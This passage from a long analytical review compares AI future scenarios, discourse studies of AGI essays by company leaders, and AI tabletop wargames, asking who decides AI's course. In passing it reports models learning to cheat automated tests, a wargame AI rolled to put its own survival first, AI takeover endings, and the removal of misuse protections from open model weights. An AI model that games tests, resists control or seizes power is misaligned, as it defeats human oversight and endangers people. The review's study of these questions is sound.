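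The dates are a further difficulty. *AI 2040* assumes that without a deal companies would automate AI research in 2030, which leaves time for an election and a new president. But in September 2026 Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about an even chance of this happening by the end of 2028, and in November he and his colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. On that timeline, the intelligence explosion would already have started when a new president took office in January 2029, so the current president would probably have to act for governments to decide in time.

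### The missing takeover

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the plan assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's view by 2028, including the beliefs that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy makes no sense without a China policy. The reader thought most politicians saw AI and China as separate issues.

Kokotajlo's account of Washington is nearly the opposite. He told Lawfare that the project wrote about a race with China because "that's where D.C. is at". He may be right, but this answers only half of the objection. A president who believes in the race, but doesn't believe the winner could lose control of its AI, has good reason to choose Plan D. Plan A requires a president who believes both. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts of the plan, thinks that talking so much about the race reinforces it,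 and Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo might have a point.

The same reader asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies. The Defense Production Act and earlier nationalisations offer a legal basis. The United States has also taken drastic action against an industry before, when it banned alcohol, and candidates competing to sound tough on unpopular companies might find a takeover irresistible.

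*AI 2040* does include a takeover. Under Plan B, according to Hamamoto, the president merges the major American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project. But that takeover is part of a campaign against China. The reader had in mind one driven by anger at home, which could happen under almost any plan. Kokotajlo comes closest to an answer when he warns Lawfare that if every frontier company is in one country, its government could nationalise them, so that "one man controls all the AIs". This is a good reason to oppose a takeover, but it doesn't explain why an ambitious president would refrain from one.

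The reader also doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership. This objection is less convincing, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets international inspectors into privately owned chemical plants. Still, the omission matters, because a takeover would leave the decisions to one government and end the spread of power that Plan A is supposed to achieve. In *Plan A* (2026), a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen wrote that the team was especially uncertain about American domestic governance, which is "inherently social and political" and further outside its expertise. That is a serious weakness, because the scenario depends on what governments do.

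China's consent is doubtful too. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would welcome an "enforced tie" because it is losing the race. But Hamamoto reports that the deal gives the United States 35% of computing power and robots, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz thinks Beijing might accept equality but would reject any deal that made American superiority permanent.

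Since publication, the writers have shifted towards regulating at home before making a deal with China. Kokotajlo regrets that "nothing important" happens in the story before the deal, and now expects domestic regulation to make a deal easier. He also thinks it would slow China directly, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress. The project's August 2026 proposals include making companies devote perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers, or letting them automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Either law would change what a company does with its best model, which Congress's Transparency Act in the story does not do.

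### Investors, hackers and dominant companies

Most AI scenarios written for governments are less ambitious. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five of them, each with two endings. The scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and in whether one actor or many control advanced AI. CFG based them on desk research and consultation with experts, and says they are not predictive.

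In the "Plateau" scenario, AI progress slows because companies run out of good data and their models learn to cheat on automated tests. At the start of 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. FrontierAI's decision matters, but it is the same in both endings. The endings differ in whether the run succeeds, which nobody decides.

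After that, outsiders determine what happens. If the run disappoints, the chief executive makes an offhand remark about an "AI winter", investors leave, and many start-ups close. If it succeeds, a rival called OmniAI publishes the weights of a similar model, with protections against misuse. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the protections, and criminals use the altered model to launch a wave of cyberattacks. By mid-2028 the American, European and Chinese governments have banned the open publication of very large models. The collective passes the removal test without access to OmniAI's systems, which would be almost impossible in *AI 2027*, where the best models are secret.

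"Plateau" already describes 2026 poorly, since progress has sped up rather than stalled. Its two endings still help show who can act when new models are public or investors have time to lose patience.

In CFG's "Big AI" scenario, companies end up in charge without an intelligence explosion. AI agents transform many industries but still need human supervision. After a series of deepfake crises in 2027, the United States moves towards restricting open models and investors demand closed ones. A few companies come to dominate daily life, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. Regulation is part of the decisive turn, because restricting open models weakens the dominant companies' cheapest competitors.

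### Employers and lenders in Citrini's 2028

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has passed 10 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Citrini presented it as a scenario rather than a prediction.

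The crisis begins because AI works well. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and earn higher profits. Dismissed workers spend less, so other companies lose sales, cut costs and buy more AI. The damage then spreads to lenders, because well-paid employees can no longer support the mortgages and business loans that banks and funds had considered safe. Meanwhile, AI agents shop around for consumers, which hurts companies that profit from habit or inconvenience.

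Frontier companies supply the technology, but the decisive event is thousands of employers choosing to cut staff. Removing any one employer from the scenario would change nothing, because its competitors would still make cuts, but removing all of them would stop the crisis. The protagonist is therefore employers as a group, even though they never meet or vote. Government gets involved late, when tax receipts have fallen and there is disagreement over how to support people who have lost their jobs.

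Shares of several companies discussed in the memo, including DoorDash and American Express, fell on the first trading day after publication. News reports attributed part of the fall to Citrini, though investors were also worried about new tariffs. The episode suggests that some investors found the story plausible enough to sell, or expected others to sell. It is very weak evidence about whether unemployment will reach 10 percent, and a fall in DoorDash's share price does not change which models AI companies train.

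Some steps in Citrini's scenario are also weak. If AI makes goods much cheaper, people may spend the savings elsewhere and create new jobs. Governments and central banks can support spending within months, as they did during the pandemic. The scenario works only if layoffs outpace both the new jobs and this support, so it depends on slow institutions almost as much as *AI 2027* does.

### Power without a decider

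*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, goes further and has no protagonist. It is an argument about a process rather than a dated story. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create things. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose one of their main reasons to serve those interests.

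A state that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If most of its revenue comes from AI companies, it loses less by ignoring its citizens. Kokotajlo shares this worry, and 80,000 Hours quotes him describing people without jobs as "just mouths to feed" from a government's point of view. Each change also makes the next one easier. Companies that have replaced their staff can lobby for rules that suit automated firms, and citizens with less economic power are less able to resist.

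Under the removal test, this scenario has no decisive actor, because someone else would always have taken the same step. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers to a cheaper rival, and an official who refuses AI advice may be replaced by one who accepts it. The scenario doesn't require an AI to seize power or a company to have a secret lead. The process could take decades, though faster AI would give people less time to notice it.

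One objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and vote to prevent it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues would answer that seeing the problem isn't enough when any company or country that acts alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Much depends on whether voters still have enough power to impose a common rule by the time they want one. If they do, legislatures become the protagonists.

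### Speed, secrecy and the choice of protagonist

| Scenario | Assumed speed of progress | Main decider | Regulators and courts | Users and markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Very fast and secret | OpenBrain's leaders and officials, then AIs | Too slow or uninformed; no company sues | They supply money and buy products |
| *Situational Awareness* | Very fast, with growing secrecy | The US government and a few hundred researchers | Little role for AI regulators; courts are a background safeguard | They pay for growth until Congress does |
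| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Fast until 2029, then deliberately slowed | The American and Chinese governments | Regulators control the pace; courts get more information | They operate under government limits |
| "Plateau" | Slow | Investors in one ending, hackers and governments in the other | Governments ban large open models in one ending; courts play no part | Investors withdraw in one ending |
| "Big AI" | Gradual | A few dominant companies | Restrictions on open models help the largest companies | Users become dependent; investors demand closed models |
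| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Fast and commercial | Employers | Government reacts late; courts are marginal | Job losses, spending and credit drive events |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Any speed | Nobody | The state gradually needs its citizens less | Competition rewards replacing people |

Secrecy seems to matter more than fast progress in making companies the protagonists. Progress is very fast in both *Situational Awareness* and Citrini's scenario, but the state takes over in the first and employers drive events in the second. Citrini's employers can act because the best AI is on sale, and the governments in *AI 2040* make companies publish their research. The wish list in AI Futures Project's plan also includes limiting the gap between the models that companies use internally and those available to everyone else. "Big AI" is an exception, since its companies gain power mainly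 through products that everyone can see. *AI as Normal Technology* is a partial exception, since AI spreads slowly in it and its many decision-makers would remain important even if invention were secret.

The speed of takeoff can also depend on who decides. *AI 2040* starts Plans A to D from the same technology in 2029, but projects that takeoff will last about one year if companies control the pace and six if governments do. Company control leads to the fast takeoff in these scenarios, though someone comparing only the finished stories might conclude that speed had put the companies in charge.

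Seven texts are far too few to settle whether faster scenarios tend to put companies in charge. If six unrelated scenarios were split evenly between fast and slow, and three had company protagonists for reasons unrelated to speed, those three would still be exactly the fast ones one time in 20. The match in the actual texts is less exact, and the texts aren't unrelated, since *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* share four authors, and Alexander contributed to both. Choosing texts because they have different deciders also guarantees variety in the table.

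The writers' jobs explain which actors decide in each scenario about as well as assumptions about speed or secrecy do. Former OpenAI employees wrote about AI companies, investors wrote about markets, and a policy institute in Brussels gave governments and Europe larger roles. Larsen wants people to write many more scenarios, both predictions and plans. If former lab staff, investors and officials all started from the same assumptions about speed and secrecy, readers could better tell how much the choice of actors depends on the technology and how much on the writer.

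## Discourse studies: how AGI texts assign authority

A writer's job can influence whom the writer puts in charge, and the leaders of AI companies are an extreme case because they sell the technology whose future they describe. Several scholars have examined how such writing, often without argument, leads readers to accept that certain people should make decisions about AI.

### Two essays by chief executives

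Barkett compared two essays from 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's essay appeared in September and has about 1,000 words, while Amodei's appeared in October and is roughly ten times as long. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines what a text includes, what it omits and whose authority its wording supports. Both essays make the same four moves, which Barkett calls self-exemption, teleological naturalization, qualified acknowledgment and implicit indispensability.

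Self-exemption means rejecting the role of prophet and then taking it up. Amodei says he has mostly avoided writing about AI's benefits, partly because company leaders who do so sound like propagandists and partly because he dislikes grandiosity. He then predicts that AI will defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan. Barkett rejects the sympathetic reading that the introduction is ordinary caution, because real caution would narrow the claims that follow and Amodei's doesn't. Altman is a weaker example because he only concedes, in one sentence, that the story "will not be an entirely positive" one.

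Teleological naturalization means presenting the companies' choices as the next stage of history. Altman puts an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces decades of research and investment to three words, "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI offers a quicker way there.

In qualified acknowledgment, the writer admits a problem but leaves the argument unchanged. Altman mentions job losses, then says that nobody misses the lamplighter's trade. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of the physical world and the need for data, but still guesses that AI could make biological discovery at least ten times faster. Barkett thinks the number makes a guess look like a calculation. That seems a little harsh, since the limits are presumably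 why Amodei's main guess is tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

Implicit indispensability matters most for the choice of protagonist. A company becomes necessary to the future without ever appearing as a business, and neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or what investors expect. Suppose the chief executive of Larch, the invented company from the removal test, writes: "We have always fought disease. With powerful AI, we can end it within ten years. Every month of delay costs lives." This short passage contains all five of the mechanisms that Barkett identifies:

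- "We" means humanity in one sentence and Larch in the next.
- Disease is the problem and AI is the solution, so Larch's research programme looks like a response to human need.
- No university, public laboratory or slower approach appears as an alternative.
- Readers believe the ten-year estimate because its author runs Larch, and the estimate makes Larch look more important.
- Anyone who wants to slow down has to answer for the deaths.

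Barkett traces only the first three of these closely in the two essays and finds the others more diffuse.

The essays treat AI's arrival as inevitable but a good outcome as dependent on who builds it. This lets them present companies as indispensable even if AGI would arrive without them. According to Barkett, neither essay gives the state a legitimate role in shaping AI's future, and Amodei's presents it mainly as a military and geopolitical instrument. Poor countries appear as beneficiaries. Amodei imagines sub-Saharan Africa reaching China's current income per person within a decade, but gives Africans no part in deciding how.

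Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the position that OpenAI and Anthropic share, since rivals with different public images would otherwise have reasons to sound different. The study can't easily establish this, because genre could easily explain a similarity between two essays of the same kind, even though it couldn't explain their differences. Barkett also identified the four moves in the same two essays that they are meant to explain. A better test would be to look for the moves in essays from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as Barkett suggests, and in essays by the heads of drug companies or railways.

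Close reading can show how a text assigns authority, but not whether readers accept it. Barkett acknowledges this and describes the essays as attempts to project an imaginary rather than proof that one has become established.

### Manifestos from outside the companies

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) chose three texts by people who don't run frontier AI companies. They took one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised communities. They compared the future each writer wants, how each views the present social order, the role each gives to science and technology, and how much freedom each thinks people have to change course.

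| Text | Who should act | How other people appear |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | "We", meaning humanity and sometimes the builders of AI | As beneficiaries |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | The builders of AI, mostly by implication | The state as an instrument; the poor as beneficiaries |
| MIRI, *The Problem* | Governments acting together | AI laboratories as failing to take the danger seriously |
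| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Entrepreneurs and engineers | Regulators and critics as obstacles |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | Affected communities, who may refuse a technology | Markets as a poor guide to research |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts they study are deterministic, because each treats AI's path as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. But every warning takes this form. A doctor who tells a smoker to expect lung disease unless he quits isn't a determinist. The label fits DAIR's text especially badly, since it mainly argues that people can decide not to build something.

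The three texts are similarly urgent but differ in whether they give the leading role to governments, entrepreneurs or local communities. Fear of superintelligence therefore doesn't by itself make a company the protagonist. MIRI's text, for example, proposes an international "off switch" for AI development.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find similar assumptions in government policy. For example, the 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations for regulatory duties, which treats larger training runs as more dangerous. They acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviewing the people involved. A manifesto and a policy could also resemble each other because their writers faced the same facts.

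### When warnings give companies authority

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that frightening predictions, like hopeful ones, can serve the companies. The paper distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises a product soon and fades when the product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check it now. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements and documents from prominent figures in AGI, some of which Belsunces Gonçalves found with ChatGPT's help. These examples illustrate the argument but can't show how common such statements are.

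The paper describes nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Without an agreed definition of AGI, for instance, nobody can prove that a company has failed to build it. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set their own benchmark for AGI at $100 billion in profits.

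On this account, warnings about extinction make technology leaders look like "ethical guards of the AI future". If AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone, the people who understand it best seem to be the ones who should control it. One of the paper's examples is Altman, who warned the US Senate about AI's dangers in 2023 while also backing one solution, Worldcoin's identity system for an age of AI.

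Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as a fiction partly on the grounds that it isn't technically feasible, a claim that is hard to maintain given how much AI now speeds up AI research. The paper also lists, among many shifting timelines, a 2011 estimate by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg that gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028. That now looks like a very good forecast.

The point about authority holds even if a warning is true, because a true warning can also make the person who gives it look indispensable. But it doesn't apply to every warning. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for AI development to be shut down. That would close the companies' main projects, so the article is hard to read as support for their control.

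### Whether the findings fit scenarios by critics

*AI 2027* differs from the chief executives' essays on several of Barkett's points. It openly presents OpenBrain as a business, with revenue, rivals and influence in Washington. It also doesn't subsume the risks in an optimistic story, since almost everyone dies in one ending. Its writers offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, whereas the chief executives' essays leave alternatives out.

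One mechanism Barkett describes, the authority that comes from having been close to the technology, does apply here. *AI 2027* lists experience at OpenAI among its sources, and its introduction cites predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) begins by telling senators that forecasting was part of his job at OpenAI, then says he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. The companies and their best-known critics therefore both ask for trust on the basis of inside experience.

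*Situational Awareness* is closer to the two chief executives' essays, because it presents a government project as inevitable and uses "we" for people who see what others can't. But Aschenbrenner expects the state to take over, and neither essay gives the state that role.

### *AI 2027* as a funding pitch

The blogger SE Gyges sees much less distance between *AI 2027* and the companies, and in August 2025 called it a funding pitch for OpenAI, on which OpenBrain seems to be based. OpenAI had earned $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $9 billion. By Gyges's estimate, it would run out of money within five years unless it kept raising more or its research led to far greater profits. In *AI 2027*, such profits are on their way before the money would run out. OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion by October 2027, and no American rival seriously threatens it.

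Gyges argues that Kokotajlo spent years at OpenAI thinking about how it could win a race, and still sees AI from that position after leaving. Gyges doesn't accuse the writers of dishonesty or of taking OpenAI's money. Gyges also notices that where the evidence is uncertain, for instance on whether benchmark scores predict useful research, the scenario's answer tends to be the one that would suit OpenAI.

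*AI 2027* anticipates part of this criticism in a footnote, which denies mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that the events won't happen. Kokotajlo also risked losing millions of dollars of OpenAI shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. In 2019, three years before he joined OpenAI, he had already argued that a secretive project could pull ahead, using DeepMind as the example. Gyges answers that the general idea may be old, but the specific path in *AI 2027*, including the commercial setting, closely matches OpenAI's strategy.

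Some readers thought the scenario also flattered the US government. One of its writers replied that they had meant to show the opposite, an incompetent government overpowered by lobbyists and chief executives, and regretted that this hadn't come through.

A forecast can help AI companies raise money even if its writers hope to stop them. The AI Futures Project summarises the prediction in *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which is not an obvious selling point. But investors can believe the growth figures and ignore the endings, much as Aschenbrenner's fund made money from a forecast full of warnings.

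A claim that suits OpenAI can also be true. OpenAI's revenue kept up with the scenario in 2025. Gyges doubted that AI coding tools would speed up research much, but that doubt looks weak after METR's findings at Anthropic. The criticism of the scenario's perspective holds up better, because the real race was closer than the scenario's, and a scenario with three equal companies would have been harder to write from inside one of them.

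### How a warning can strengthen the insiders

A warning that a few insiders will decide everything can discourage the people who might prevent it. In an interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running huge numbers of copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then "get to decide almost everything", and nobody yet knows how to choose their values. A law student who believes this, even one who doesn't admire the companies, may reasonably conclude that a career in regulation is pointless and apply to an AI company instead. If many people do the same, talent moves from regulators to the companies, and the prediction becomes a little more likely to come true.

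The effect could also be the opposite, because an alarmed reader may decide to strengthen the institutions that fail in the story. None of the three discourse studies measured which response is more common. Scenario writers can influence the response by showing why an institution fails. If a regulator fails because it learned about a model too late, the reader can see what to fix, whereas leaving the regulator out of the story only teaches the reader that it doesn't matter.

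### Who read *AI 2027*

About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to Rodriguez, although many presumably didn't finish reading the scenario. The best-known reader is Vice President JD Vance. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), an interview in Rome published on May 21, 2025, Vance said he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". He didn't give its title, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, because six days earlier the *New York Times* had published Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*.

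Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders use much the same argument for keeping Agent-4 running. Gyges took Vance's answer as proof that the scenario had failed as a warning and had left its most powerful reader thinking about the race. Another reader replied that getting a vice president to consider a pause at all was a great success for any piece of writing, and that Washington had been preoccupied with competition from China for more than a decade. The second view seems fairer, since Vance didn't need a scenario to make him worry about China.

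It is unclear whether reading *AI 2027* changed what Vance did. In February 2025, seven weeks before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). In September 2026 he spoke of "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this with the Trump administration's advocacy of deregulation, and reported that his unease concerned certain uses of AI and the habit of treating it as a person. That is a different worry from a company losing control of its model. None of these statements identifies a decision he would have made differently had he not read *AI 2027*. Private influence is possible, since officials don't always explain what changed their minds.

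Kokotajlo's Senate testimony on September 30, 2026 is evidence that he had access to senators, not that policy changed. He spoke to a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He drew on the July attack on Hugging Face by about a thousand AI agents, and warned that companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. That attack may have done as much as *AI 2027* to make senators want to hear from him.

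Advocates of regulation also use such forecasts. In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* cited predictions of rapid progress to support national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. The forecasts gave the group a new argument for audits it had already recommended to the Trump administration.

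## Tabletop exercises and psychology experiments

*AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises. Players may do things nobody planned, so the exercises can provide evidence, partly independent of the writers, about who would make the decisions. But the organisers still choose the cast, the starting date and the rules, and each of these choices can favour one protagonist before play begins.

### The AI 2027 exercise

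The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says the team has run its exercise more than 30 times. Each game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The game begins in April of the scenario's 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

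*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an appeal for a software developer, gives the US president, China and a frontier AI company's chief executive as examples of roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to do safety research at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in a game whose other roles included the president, his chief of staff and one man representing the entire AI safety community. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that would put its own survival before the good of humanity. According to Adler, every character was someone with influence over AI development and its effects. That is a sensible way to cast a four-hour game, but it means that the organisers have partly decided who matters before the game starts.

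According to an earlier page by the AI Futures Project, players say what their actor would do and what effect it would have. If others disagree, they discuss it briefly out of character, and the facilitators make a ruling. A move therefore succeeds if the people in the room find it plausible.

Most games end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The AI Futures Project also reports that governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel, ceding power to the leading company", but doesn't give a count. "Sometimes" suggests that governments keep power in other games, so the exercises don't support a story in which the company always wins control.

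The exercises and the scenario are also hard to separate. The games begin from the scenario's world, and before publication the AI Futures Project based two draft endings partly on what tended to happen in the games. The organisers start in April 2027 because they think major government intervention is unlikely before then, so the games can't test that assumption. By April, OpenBrain has already decided to keep Agent-2 to itself and China has stolen it. Both decisions passed the removal test.

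The games are more informative when the organisers change one role and leave the others roughly as they were. In one version, the American executive branch was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer an American government and a leading company that weren't afraid of an AI takeover. Two games prove very little, especially since the AI's goals varied and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, but they suggest that the decisive actor is the American executive branch rather than a company. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask such conditional questions, because officials can't tell from a probability alone whether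 anything they do would change it.

### Games about races and games about crises

A group of academics has run a different game, Intelligence Rising, since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes players at a table with cards and dice, acting as government leaders and company executives. They usually form four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu.

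*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the experiences of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. It reports that races between AI developers were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Company and national interests were hard to align, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

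These patterns differ from *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain and the White House agree on most things and, in the race ending, the president turns down China's offer of a pause. In Intelligence Rising, conflicts between companies and states recur, and so do treaties. But the evidence comes from facilitators' impressions of games about an AI race, not from a controlled comparison. Axios goes too far when it presents the game as confirming the fear that competition will make companies reckless. If the rules put the players in a race, their recklessness is evidence of how people behave in races, but not of whether the real companies are in one.

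RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put the government at the centre instead. All the players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Their staffs present options, a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players recommend a course of action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which an American company claims to have AGI and asks for government support. RAND ran a different crisis four times in the same format.

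The company in "Two Moonshots" can ask for help, but no player decides what it does if it is refused. The state is therefore the protagonist in every run, however weak a real government might be. This isn't a flaw in an exercise meant to prepare officials. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports that its centre has run hundreds of simulations to give policymakers and others practice in making such decisions. But hundreds of games in which officials decide are no better evidence of who will decide in reality than 30 games with a chief executive at the table.

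### What a missing player can't show

A game in which nobody plays the courts or users can't show that they don't matter, because they have no way to change the outcome. Suppose the organisers run 30 games without a judge, and the president takes over the rival companies' data centres in ten of them. We couldn't tell from these games whether a real court would stop him, even if the organisers ran another 300. They would have to give someone the role of judge in half of the games and see whether the takeovers went differently.

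The loose rules of the *AI 2027* exercise ease this limit a little, because any player could announce a lawsuit and the facilitators could rule on it. But a player has to think of it and spend time on it that could go to another move. In the game Adler played, each half-hour round covered a few months, so a year-long lawsuit would last three or four rounds. Users are even harder to include, because millions of people deciding separately whether to renew a subscription don't act as one character with one plan.

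An exercise gives better evidence that an actor lacks influence when someone plays that actor. *AGI Animals wargame* describes an adaptation of the *AI 2027* exercise with roles for animal advocates, funders, the media and farming companies as well as governments and AI companies. Over four rounds, moves by the great powers repeatedly overrode the advocates. The advocates had a chance to act and mostly failed, but this is only weak evidence that they would lack influence in reality, because the game started from a forecast its organisers called amateur and took its basic design from an exercise about great powers.

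Other games include a wider range of actors. The Endgame, a game for about 40 players, has roles for venture capitalists as well as for OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese government. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by someone who attended a preview, calls the concept extremely interesting but the game too lightweight and underdeveloped. In the planned online version of the *AI 2027* exercise, language models would play the other characters, so the organisers could run the same crisis thousands of times with and without a court to see whether the court changes the outcome. The results would depend on how a language model imagines a judge, and the stories it learned from may strongly influence that.

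### Why a detailed story seems likely

Readers don't usually get to play a scenario as a tabletop exercise, so they have to judge from the text how likely it is. Psychologists have known for decades that added detail can distort this judgement.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the most relevant test in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

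| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Added cause | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 3.1% |

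The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The analysts also answered the question about oil, while students answered the one about the flood. Tversky and Kahneman called the general error the conjunction fallacy. Adding a cause makes a story more coherent, and people seem to judge a story's probability partly by its coherence.

A more charitable interpretation is that no analyst contradicted himself, since nobody in these groups saw both versions. Someone asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, so reading about an invasion would have been useful. That person should then also raise the estimate for a breakdown in relations, so that it stays above the estimate for the detailed story. Similarly, if *AI 2027* describes a way for a company to lose control of its AI that a reader had missed, the reader can reasonably consider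 loss of control more likely. It would be a mistake, though, to consider that path more likely than loss of control overall.

The effect has held up in many later studies, but its size depends on how researchers ask the question. In Tversky and Kahneman's paper, 65 percent of respondents made the error when estimating what percentage of men in a health survey had certain characteristics, but only 25 percent did when estimating how many out of 100 men had them. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin, 2010) repeats the best-known version, in which people tend to think that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Of people answering alone and without a reward, 58 percent made the error, compared with only about 10 percent of groups of three who could earn money for the right answer. Tabletop players,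 who discuss a scenario together, may therefore be less prone to the error than solitary readers, provided that someone in the room asks about the probability of the whole chain.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A chain of events is never likelier than its least likely step. If one step has a 10 percent chance, the whole story has at most a 10 percent chance, however plausible the rest of it is. The total is usually lower. Five independent steps with an 80 percent chance each give

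0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or 33 percent. A reader who finds every step convincing may still need to bet two to one against the story.

This calculation is only right if the steps are independent. If they aren't, the chance that all five happen could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, even though each step has an 80 percent chance. It is 80 percent if the same thing causes all five, so that either all of them happen or none does. It is 0 if no two steps ever fail together, because the five separate 20 percent chances of failure then add up to 100 percent.

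AI scenarios usually fall between these extremes. Suppose AI research is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. Each step has a 95 percent chance if research is easy and a 65 percent chance if it is hard, which averages 80 percent. The chance of all five steps is then about 77 percent in the easy case and 12 percent in the hard one, or 44 percent overall. This shared uncertainty raises the total from the 33 percent it would be if the steps were independent.

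A scenario with few decision-makers can also be more probable, because one person's decisions tend to be related. A chief executive who put speed first in January will probably do so again in June. A scenario that needs a company, a legislature, a court and a foreign government each to make a particular choice can go wrong in more ways. Readers who find a story about one company convincing may therefore be partly right, since its events depend on each other. But if they are wrong about its chief executive, most of the story fails.

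The arithmetic also bears less on the choice of protagonist than on the plot. Insiders could end up deciding through thousands of different chains of events, so that outcome may be likely even if each chain is improbable. To refute the claim that insiders will decide, a critic would have to show that outsiders intervene in most of the plausible chains, and the number of steps in *AI 2027* does not show that.

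Reading more scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described asking specialists to consider detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada. After they had considered many possibilities, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to well over 100 percent. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this. Someone who reads ten vivid AI scenarios should check that the probabilities they assign leave some chance of a future that none of the scenarios describes.

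### Imagining an outcome

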